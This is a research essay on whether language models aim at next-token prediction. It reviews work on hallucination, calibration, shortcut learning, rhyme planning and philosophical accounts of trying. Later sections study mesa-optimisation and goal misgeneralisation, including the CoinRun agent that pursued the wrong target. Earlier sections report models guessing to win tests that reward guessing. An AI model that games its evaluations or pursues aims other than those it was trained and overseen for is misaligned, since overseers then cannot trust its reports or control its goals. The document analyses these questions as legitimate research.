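The model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know". But people who write down a birthday usually know it, so a base model that always answered this way would predict their writing badly, and its $\delta$ would be close to 1. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. The reason, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, is that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

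How often a base model can be expected to hallucinate depends on how many facts it has missed. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates this using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many of the things in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. The later paper extends the result to models that answer prompts and can abstain.

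Suppose the training text includes 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's method, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can only guess those, so it should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how many others are missing, and a model might memorise all of them and still have to guess the missing ones.

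The exact theorem subtracts some terms for chance variation. The minimum error rate it guarantees, before subtracting any miscalibration, is about 18% with 100 million statements but only about 8% with one million. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. This is true of birthdays but not of spelling, which base models rarely get wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

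### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training reduces hallucination and could teach a model to admit ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists partly because most of the tests developers use give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten widely used tests they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

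The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

In the first comparison, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so the first comparison had mostly measured willingness to guess.

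Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. With the remedy, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 under a scoring rule that deducted a point for each wrong answer, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

They then told the models how abstaining would be scored. The models abstained more often as the credit for it increased, but not often enough. When abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

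These results show that the usual tests favour guessing and that recent models guess too much. They don't show that the tests cause the guessing, because nobody in these experiments trained a model under different tests. GPT-5-mini is also newer than o4-mini and abstains far more, so OpenAI evidently accepted some loss of accuracy. This explanation of why hallucination persists has weaker support than the theorem about pretraining. It also concerns a different pressure, because the tests affect models through developers' choices and aren't part of the next-token loss.

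### Confidence and accuracy

A weather forecaster's predictions are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Well-calibrated predictions may still be of little use, as when a model gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365.

The next-token loss favours calibrated probabilities for tokens, but the same answer can take many forms, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured calibration by meaning. They asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the responses that gave the same answer, and took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. This may differ from the confidence the model would state if asked. They tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights on four sets of mathematical and factual questions, in more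 than 650 evaluations.

Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. Shifting a little probability away from the answers it rates most likely would lower its loss by about 0.02 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Their theory then assumes that pretraining makes every such improvement that is easy to learn.

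A model can easily adjust the probabilities of its answers only if it can estimate their distribution before writing the first token, because the adjustment has to start there. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models that reason first or have been trained with reinforcement learning.

The results were consistent with this. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion weights. Small models answered fewer questions correctly, but their confidence was correspondingly lower.

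Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. Their most frequent answer to the easier problems was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave other answers. If 60% of the attempts at every question give the right answer, the model's confidence in its most frequent answer is 60%, while its accuracy is 100%.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. This is expected when all right answers earn the same reward, because the model then does best by always giving the most likely answer. OpenAI had reported a similar change in GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but lost much of that calibration after reinforcement learning.

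Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with a different loss on pairs of responses in which one was preferred, was significantly miscalibrated. Because the data differed as well as the loss, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, but it suggests that miscalibration depends on the kind of post-training.

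Losing calibration isn't always a fault. An assistant that admits it doesn't know someone's birthday is a poor model of how people write about birthdays, but by the theorem on hallucination, a calibrated model would have to make some birthdays up.

### How much comes from the objective

Many of these effects may come more from the training text than from next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely answers, and that any statistical learner would do better on common tasks. Kalai and colleagues also note that their theorem applies to any model that fits the distribution of text, whether or not it works one token at a time.

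The objective alone does not imply that a shift cipher of 13 is easier for a model than a shift of 12. To predict that, one also has to know that people often use a shift of 13 in online forums. McCoy and colleagues can reply that their approach always included the training text as part of the problem. That is a good defence of the approach, but it means that "next-token predictor" is only part of the description that yields the predictions.

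The design of the network seems to matter less. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared transformers with two other kinds of network, using more than 1,400 snapshots taken during training. Three measures together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probability that each model gave to a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. All the models went through similar phases, first matching the frequencies of single words and then those of longer and longer sequences.

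All of the models learned to predict the next token of English text, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data. A figure of 98% also doesn't mean that models do little else, because most words are easy to predict and the harder ones may depend on quite different abilities.

To isolate the objective's effect, researchers have to keep the text fixed and change how the model learns from it. The reinforcement pre-training experiment came close to this, and the two training procedures it compared had opposite effects on the model's reasoning. The objective therefore matters as well as the data, but it doesn't fully determine behaviour, since two models can have the same loss and behave differently.

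McCoy and colleagues point out that people also read probable sentences more easily and do better at tasks they have practised. Students also guess in examinations that don't penalise wrong answers. If favouring likely text made something a next-token predictor, people would be next-token predictors too. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to likelihood because they can use working memory and explicit reasoning to apply one method to every version of a task. They didn't test people on the same tasks, so this is a guess, although it fits o1's smaller gap in performance between common and rare tasks.

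None of these predictions requires the model to have an aim. McCoy and colleagues write of a system's "goal", but their own comparison with back pain shows that the word need not imply one. The human spine is still shaped by our ancestors' walking on four legs, but nobody thinks it is trying to walk that way. When GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted", it failed both to decode the message and to predict the correct next token, so the mistake is no evidence that it was trying to do one rather than the other.

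## What the objective leaves undetermined inside a model

McCoy and colleagues predicted outward behaviour, which could come from very different computations inside a model. Many settings of the weights can reach the same next-token loss on the training text but differ in how they compute their probabilities and in what they do with other text. Philosophers of science call this kind of problem underdetermination, when the evidence fits several theories equally well.

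### Same loss, different models

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make the claim precise in *Position* with an artificial language. Each text is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab" or "aaabbb". Every text therefore obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no "a" comes after a "b".

Suppose that two models predict this language perfectly, and that a user gives each of them "abaa", which breaks the second rule. One model adds "bb", so that the numbers match. The other stops at once. Training can't favour either of them, because the difference between their losses on whole texts is

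$$L(p_1)-L(p_2)=\sum_x r(x)\log\frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)}$$

where $r(x)$ is the frequency of text $x$ in the language, and $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ are the probabilities the two models give it. No text in the language begins with "abaa", so the way a model continues it never enters the sum. Neither model would write "abaa" by itself, but a user can type it.

Human language has no such clean boundary, since almost any string of words could turn up somewhere. But a model can lose an ability while barely raising its loss if the ability matters only for rare text. For example, when a prompt lists twenty English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, many language models can work out the task from the examples. This ability is called in-context learning. Suppose a model gives the right translation a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1, and is then altered so that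 both get about 0.45, with the runner-up very slightly ahead. A program that always picks the most likely token will now always pick the wrong one, but the average loss on that token rises by only about 0.31 nats. If one token in a million comes at the end of such a prompt, the average loss over the whole training text rises by about 0.0000003 nats.

Reizinger and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model of how text arises. For any increase in loss, however small, there is an altered model that stays within that increase but fails at in-context learning on sufficiently long prompts. This is possible because prompts with this exact structure become exponentially rarer as the number of examples grows. The proof gives no reason to expect that training would produce such a model.

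Two networks with different weights can assign identical probabilities to every possible text. No test of their outputs could tell them apart, but further training could make those outputs differ, because a gradient step depends on the weights. If a developer fine-tuned both networks on the same examples, the resulting models might differ in ability.

To test the artificial language in practice, Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on it and gave them prompts that break the second rule. They measured how often the models still made the numbers match. Some of the models also received extra training on rule-breaking prompts, either with completions that matched the numbers or with completions that didn't:

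| Training | Loss on held-out text | Numbers matched after a rule-breaking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 0.0215 | 44% |
| With extra non-matching examples | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra matching examples | 0.0199 | 83% |

The extra examples changed the objective, so we can't infer from the last two rows what ordinary training would find. They do confirm that networks with nearly the same next-token loss can behave in opposite ways. Even with ordinary training, the share of matching completions ranged from 34% to 63% across 20 runs with different random seeds.

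A network with random weights scores zero on this test, and the loss does not depend on the test score, so something else must account for the 44%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network design and training procedure to arrive at some solutions rather than others. A transformer may learn the rule about matching numbers more easily in a general form than in one that fails after "aba".

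The freedom is not unlimited. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, suppose that hidden concepts, such as a text's topic or language, generate both the text so far and the next token. They show that if a model's probabilities are correct, and some further conditions hold, then its last hidden state must take approximately the form

$$f(x)\approx A\,[\log p(c_i\mid x)]_i+b$$

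where $p(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability of each combination of concepts given the text $x$, and $A$ and $b$ are fixed numbers for a given model. A network that predicts well enough would thus have to carry information about the concepts in a fairly simple form. One of the conditions is that the text nearly determines the concepts, which seems more plausible for its language than for its author's mood. The theorem also concerns only the last step before the logits. The layers below could arrive at the same hidden state in many ways, and the theorem doesn't cover prompts that never occur in training.

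### A path-finder that can't find paths

In *Position*, researchers had to add special training to get a model with a low loss and the wrong behaviour. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, got one without it, using a puzzle a person could solve in a few seconds.

The puzzle is a star-shaped map with several arms leading out from the centre. In an example with two arms, one runs 5→8→2→7 and the other 5→1→9→4. The prompt lists the links in random order (9–4, 5–8, 2–7, 1–9, 8–2, 5–1), then gives the start, 5, and the goal, 4. The model has to write the path 5, 1, 9, 4. The easy way to solve it is to work backwards, because only one link leads into 4, only one into 9, and so on back to the centre.

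Under teacher forcing, however, the model's input at every step includes the correct path so far. Once the input includes "1", the model can find "9" by following the link that starts with 1, and then find "4" in the same way, without using the goal. Only the first step out of the centre requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer.

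Several networks were trained on 200,000 maps until they got every training answer right, then tested on writing whole paths for new maps of the same shape. They found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is around half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. A pretrained GPT-2 did no better, and neither did Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

To check that the shortcut was responsible, Bachmann and Nagarajan made the first step of the path random. The network had learned to follow an arm but not to choose one, and in nearly all cases it followed the arm it was put on to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

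A network that could really find paths would get all the training answers right, but so did this one, presumably by memorising the first steps. On new maps their scores differ, but by less than one might expect if individual tokens are counted. With five arms of four points each, a network that guesses the arm and is then shown each correct point as it goes gets 80% of the tokens right, though it finds only 20% of the paths when it has to write them itself.

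Two changes to the training helped. Even small networks trained from scratch learned the task when they had to write the path backwards from the goal. A perfect predictor would do equally well in either order, as with the products of two primes. The other change replaced the earlier steps of the path in the input with a meaningless placeholder, which removed the information the shortcut relied on. This made training too hard in most cases, but on some of the easier maps the network learned to find new paths, and it learned the later steps first.

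Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the original failure to what the network still has to learn once it has the shortcut. Working backwards along an arm takes several operations in a row, and an error in any of them makes the first step wrong. The network could have learned those operations one at a time from the answers to the later steps, but the shortcut already predicts these answers. It would have to find the whole chain at once, with only the answer to the first step as feedback. With ten candidates for each of five operations, it would have to search 100,000 combinations.

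### Orbits without gravity

In the path-finding task, the shortcut eventually gives wrong answers to the problem the network trained on. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated planets orbiting a sun in ten million solar systems, turned the positions into tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict what came next. This network, by contrast, predicted accurately on new solar systems, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

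The simulation used Newton's laws, so a network that had learned them could have predicted the orbits. To test whether this network had learned them, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They reasoned that a network already using something like Newton's law should need only a few examples to do this well. But the fine-tuned network predicted the forces in our solar system poorly.

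The researchers then fine-tuned the network on more data and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the program found that the network's force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses and did not depend on distance. It found a different and equally strange formula for each of the other four samples. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, speeds and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

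A network could also predict these orbits without Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet moves in an ellipse, as Kepler had worked out before Newton was born. The network could fit an ellipse to a planet's earlier positions and continue along it without computing a force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a transformer can learn to do either. They gave it positions as ordinary numbers instead of splitting each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and added some noise to the positions in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many earlier positions the network could see, then tested how well a simple linear formula could read certain quantities from its hidden states (1 would be a perfect fit):

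| Earlier positions available | Fit for the shape of the ellipse | Fit for the gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Both networks were trained to predict the next position in the same kind of orbit. The one with a long context came to represent Kepler's ellipses, while the one with a short context came to represent Newton's forces. The long-context network also predicted better, because a curve fitted through many noisy points is more reliable than a force estimated from two. Selecting the model with the lower loss would therefore have favored the one that did not represent Newton's law.

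These results come from reading the networks' hidden states, which doesn't show that the networks used the information found there. Vafa and colleagues' method, which tests how a network learns a new task, could instead miss the right quantities if the network contains them in a form that fine-tuning on forces doesn't reveal.

Vafa and colleagues also studied the board game Othello, where the shortcut was closer to the training task. They took a network that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. The network often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. An objective that depends only on which moves are legal now does not distinguish between two positions that allow the same next moves, even if they will lead to different games.

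### Rhymes and line breaks

Prediction can also produce more elaborate structure than people had expected. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". It might have written the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" before it began.

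To find out, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit", and the words leading up to it also changed. They also suppressed both features and added one for "green", but this affected the last word only when they did this at the line break.

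When the researchers added words in this way in a sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In one poem about moonlight, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so the model may not always plan, or their tool may have missed some plans.

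*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) calls rhyming poetry the cleanest published test of whether language models plan, and stresses that the evidence comes from changing the model's activity rather than just observing it. But Claude's weights are private, so other researchers have had to look for evidence of planning in open models, and their results vary a good deal.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) studied two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma, adding a feature for "around" at one position in a poem raised the probability of that word from almost nothing to 0.46. As in Claude, only one position worked. But the result fits improvisation better than planning, because that position was the last token before the rhyme and, according to a correction to the paper, intervening at the line break had no effect in either model.

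Larger models tended to show more signs of planning, but not all of them did. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, where there was nothing left to rhyme.

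In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families at more than ten sizes. Information about the coming rhyme was present in the models' internal activity at the line break, and it became easier to read as the models got larger. But when they replaced that activity, they found that only Gemma 3 27B depended on it, and the other models apparently didn't use the information.

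Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, and the models with 8 and 14 billion weights switched to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning. The result is weaker evidence of planning than the experiment on Claude, because a model that chose its rhyming word only on reaching it would also use the first line. If a model chooses the word in advance, that choice should also affect the words before it. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen took the words a model had written before the new rhyme and gave them to the same model without the intervention. It went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words can't have done much to prepare for the new one.

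The measurements also depend on the transcoder. *Planning or Improvisation?* tested seven combinations of open models and transcoders. In two, adding a feature raised the new word's probability to 0.48 in one and 0.85 in the other, enough to change the poem. In the other five, all on Qwen 3, the probability never rose above about 0.001. The size of the effect depended on the transcoder rather than the model, so failing to change the rhyme isn't good evidence that a model doesn't plan.

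Comparing Gemma 2 9B with Llama 3.1 8B doesn't isolate a cause either. Google trained Gemma 2 9B to match the next-token probabilities of a larger model, a method called distillation, whereas Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict the actual next token in its training text. The models also differ in their training text and design details, and any of these differences could explain why only one of them seems to prepare the rhyme at the line break.

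Wes Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers studied a simpler ability of Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as an old email. A line in such text ends when the next word would no longer fit, so the model has to count characters, although its input consists of tokens whose lengths aren't marked. The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in its hidden states. It represents the line width, which it can infer from earlier lines, along a similar curve. Attention rotates one curve relative to the other to determine how much room is left, and the model compares this with the length of the next word.

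The researchers could change whether the model predicted a line break by changing the position on the curve. They also found strings of characters that disrupted its count, much as an optical illusion makes two equal lines look different. Nobody designed this mechanism or taught the model to count; it developed during training because it helps predict line breaks.

### Changing the objective

If the objective determined what a model is like, changing it should produce a very different model. LLaDA, a model with eight billion weights that a team in China released in 2025, is a test of this because it learned through a method called text diffusion instead of next-token prediction. Its training program hides a random share of the tokens in each text, and the model has to predict them from the remaining tokens on either side. To write a response, it starts with every token hidden and fills them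 in over multiple steps.

LLaDA's developers reported that it did about as well as Llama 3 8B on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and that it could learn from examples in a prompt and hold a conversation after instruction tuning. Given a line from a well-known Chinese poem, though, next-token models were much better at producing the line after it than the line before, while LLaDA was almost equally good at both.

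LLaDA's loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the whole text, and next-token losses add up to that same quantity. The two kinds of training divide up the text differently, but both push a model towards the distribution of human writing, which makes the resemblance less surprising.

Some ways of dividing up the text do change the target the model is trained toward. Suppose a model has to predict two words at once, and its training text contains "The zookeeper fed the panda bamboo" and "The zookeeper fed the lion meat" equally often. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the problem. The model gets the lowest loss on each word separately by giving "panda" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each, and "bamboo" and "meat" the same. If the program then picks the two words independently, half of its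 sentences will pair the panda with meat or the lion with bamboo. A next-token model avoids this because it predicts the food given the animal already picked.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained a finished next-token model to produce several tokens per run of the network, using an ordinary next-token model to judge each group of tokens as a whole. The resulting model generated text more than three times as fast. It no longer fits the description of a program that outputs probabilities for one next token at a time, yet its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by less than 5%.

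Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, made a more controlled comparison, training models on the same text with different objectives. One group learned only to predict the next token and another to predict the next four. A third group learned to predict the next token and also to rank the words of the vocabulary by how soon they would appear. The first two columns of results are for models with about seven billion weights. The others are for much smaller networks trained on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task:

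| Objective | Choosing a sensible continuation | Trivia questions | Paths: five arms, length 3 | Paths: five arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 67.4% | 24.3% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Next four tokens | 65.9% | 23.4% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Next token and order | 68.7% | 30.9% | 100% | 100% |

On ordinary language the differences are mostly small, though the third objective had a clear advantage on trivia. On path-finding they are as large as they could be. Asking for more than the next token gives the network a reason to work out the later steps before the correct path reveals them. (The 0.1% is much worse than guessing an arm, so that network apparently hadn't even learned to follow one.)

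All three objectives include predicting the next token, so comparing them can't show how a model would turn out without it. The comparison does show that training can change what a model learns to do without changing the form of its output. After training, Zuhri and colleagues remove the part that ranks upcoming words, and what remains has exactly the same design as a next-token model.

Zuhri and colleagues also found a case where next-token loss was a poor guide to performance. They trained a fourth group of models with the version of multi-token prediction used for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. After further training on mathematics, the seven-billion-weight model in this group solved 7.5% of a set of school problems, against 50.8% for the model that predicted four tokens in the simpler way. Yet the fourth group usually had the lower next-token loss in training. The researchers suspect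 that these models had fitted the training text too closely.

These comparisons suggest that a model's general ability depends more on the training text than on how training divides that text into predictions. The division matters most when one way of making a good prediction is much easier to learn than another. But different computations can produce similar test scores, so LLaDA could match Llama on a test and still reach its answers quite differently.

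### From structure to aims

Looking inside a model can refute the claim that it only looks up which words usually follow which. In the rhyming experiment, a word Claude hadn't yet written affected the words leading up to it. A table of likely next words contains nothing that could have this effect.

Claude represented "rabbit" in advance and chose words that led to it, which is part of what we mean by trying to end the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model reached a rhyme by another route, although "habit" was already active as an alternative. These results don't establish that Claude was trying, because an outcome can be fixed in advance without anything trying to reach it, as when the punched cards of an old loom settle how a row will end before the row begins. To find an aim, researchers would have to block the routes to an outcome in many different situations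 and see whether the model kept finding new ones.

Even if Claude does aim at rhymes, aiming at a rhyme is different from aiming at a correct prediction. None of these experiments found a model that represented its own accuracy as an outcome and chose tokens to improve it. In the small models that Jacopin studied, later layers never reversed an answer that the early layers had settled on, even when it was wrong.

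## Being trained to predict and trying to predict

Whether a language model tries to predict the next token depends partly on what counts as trying. Philosophers and AI researchers define it differently, and a model could be trying by one definition but not another.

### What counts as trying

The simplest definition is based only on behaviour. A system is trying to bring about an outcome if it adapts to changing circumstances in ways that tend to produce that outcome. A cat trying to get out scratches at the door, and if nobody comes it goes to the window. Water running downhill also flows round obstacles, so to exclude it the definition must require the system to get past fairly varied obstacles, including some where it must first move away from the outcome.

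Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such explanations by how accurate, wide-ranging and easy to work out their predictions are. We could explain an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground, but we could tell when it has this desire only by seeing it fall. By contrast, if we know that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that the friend will stop after a few cups and want more tomorrow.

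If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what else is true of Lu, the model may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. In principle the training text, the objective and the weights explain this answer, but in practice nobody could work it out from them. We can predict most of it by supposing that the model believes Lu is a history professor. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that calling a model a next-word predictor may be accurate but is hard to use, and that interpretationists have some evidence that models have beliefs and desires. They mean beliefs and desires in a thin sense that doesn't require consciousness and could also apply to spiders and fish.

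A stricter definition, representationalism, requires an inner state that represents the goal and guides the system's actions. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss it alongside interpretationism. They think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, but they leave open whether any of those representations work as desires. Their best evidence of goals is coding agents, which divide a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when the tests fail. However, these agents get their goals from the user's prompt, usually start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and can behave quite differently when the prompt is slightly reworded.

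The origin of the goal and the lack of memory seem weak reasons to deny that an agent is trying. An employee can try to finish a job that somebody else chose, and a person with severe amnesia can try to find the door. The sensitivity to wording is a stronger objection, because trying requires some consistency. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent with its own desires, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour. Neither suggestion involves trying to predict tokens. If a coding agent keeps editing a program until it passes its tests, it is most obviously trying to make the tests pass.

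A model can try to predict when prediction is its task. A user can ask an assistant to guess how a sentence ends, and in reinforcement pre-training the model wrote out its reasoning about what might come next before it guessed. But people usually apply the label "next-token predictor" to everything else the model does as well, and it is hard to say what a correct prediction would be in those cases. When an assistant writes a recipe, there is no existing text to match, and the next token is whatever the program picks from the model's own probabilities.

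### The chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks which desires would best explain a chatbot's replies. The approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should attribute beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict it, and only as many as we need to predict it.

Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked where Sally, whose favourite author was Balzac, should go if she wanted to visit the town where her favourite author was married. ChatGPT again answered Berdychiv. Someone who assumed ChatGPT believed that Balzac was married there could have predicted the gist of both answers, so by Dennett's standard it had that belief.

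Frankish attributes only one basic desire to a language model, which is to play what he calls the chat game. His reason is that people inform and warn one another because they are social creatures with needs that others can help to meet, whereas a language model has no needs. In the chat game, the player receives text and has to reply as a cooperative person would in conversation, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction. On this account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because that was a good move in the game, much as a chess program takes a bishop because that is a good move in chess.

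Frankish considers whether the game might instead be predicting the next word. He allows that this interpretation may be possible, since two descriptions can fit the same behaviour, but he thinks it would be useless. To foresee the reply about Sally, we would have to credit the model with very detailed beliefs about which words follow which, and we have no practical way to work out what those beliefs are. For an interpretationist, this is a good reason to deny that chatbots are trying to predict text.

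The chat game fits chatbots better than it fits other language models. A base model that continues a question with more of the same document isn't being cooperative, so "continuing the document" would describe its behaviour better. Frankish says we attribute more desires to people because their talk is connected with so much other behaviour. By the same reasoning, an agent that edits files and runs programs may have more aims than keeping up its side of a conversation.

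### Selecting for one thing and aiming at another

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. A designer may search through many shapes to find a bottle cap that keeps water in, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This is a strict version of the representationalist definition of trying.

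"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the criterion that training uses the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls the criterion that network uses its mesa-objective. For a language model in pretraining, the base objective is a low cross-entropy loss. The finished model's output depends on its weights and its input, and the loss is no longer used. The model might have no mesa-objective, or one unrelated to prediction.

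To show that the two objectives can differ, Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution:

1. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more copies of their genes.
2. Most of the organisms it has produced, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything.
3. People do pursue goals, but few of them care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children.
4. A process that selects for an outcome can therefore produce things that have no aims, or that aim at something else.

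One real case proves that something can happen but doesn't show how often. Hubinger and colleagues themselves don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues against using the analogy to predict that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. But the difference it points out between evolution and gradient descent also matters for aims. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, and the animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps. When they die, most of what they learned is lost, though some is passed on, as when young songbirds learn songs from adults. Over that generation, evolution has only slightly changed the balance of inherited traits. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the model's behaviour, and each step starts from the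 weights as the previous step changed them.

Genes can influence what an animal wants only indirectly, by building a brain that then learns for itself, while a gradient step changes the network directly. A wide gap between the training objective and the model's aims is therefore probably less likely than the human case suggests. It is still possible, because the gradient depends on what the network outputs on the training text, and networks can give the same outputs for different reasons.

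The blog post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* draws the opposite conclusion from the analogy, arguing that if it holds, AI systems should be much more likely to do what they were selected for. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this debate, similarly objects that denying "we train for X and get X" contradicts experience, since developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time.

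Training a network to do X can produce a system that does X without trying to. Developers who train a network to label photographs usually get one that labels photographs, but Hubinger and colleagues use this kind of network as an example of something that is not, in general, an optimiser. It labels most photographs correctly without looking for ways to make fewer mistakes.

### The agent that ran past the coin

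Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately trained an agent whose apparent aim differed from what it was rewarded for. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still dealt with the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

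An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. That small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that used another method and kept learning in the new levels without reward did turn back for the coin.

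The first agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply running to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going. However, the network's critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The critic's estimates would therefore have suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, while its behavior suggested that the goal was to run right, and neither would have pointed to the coin.

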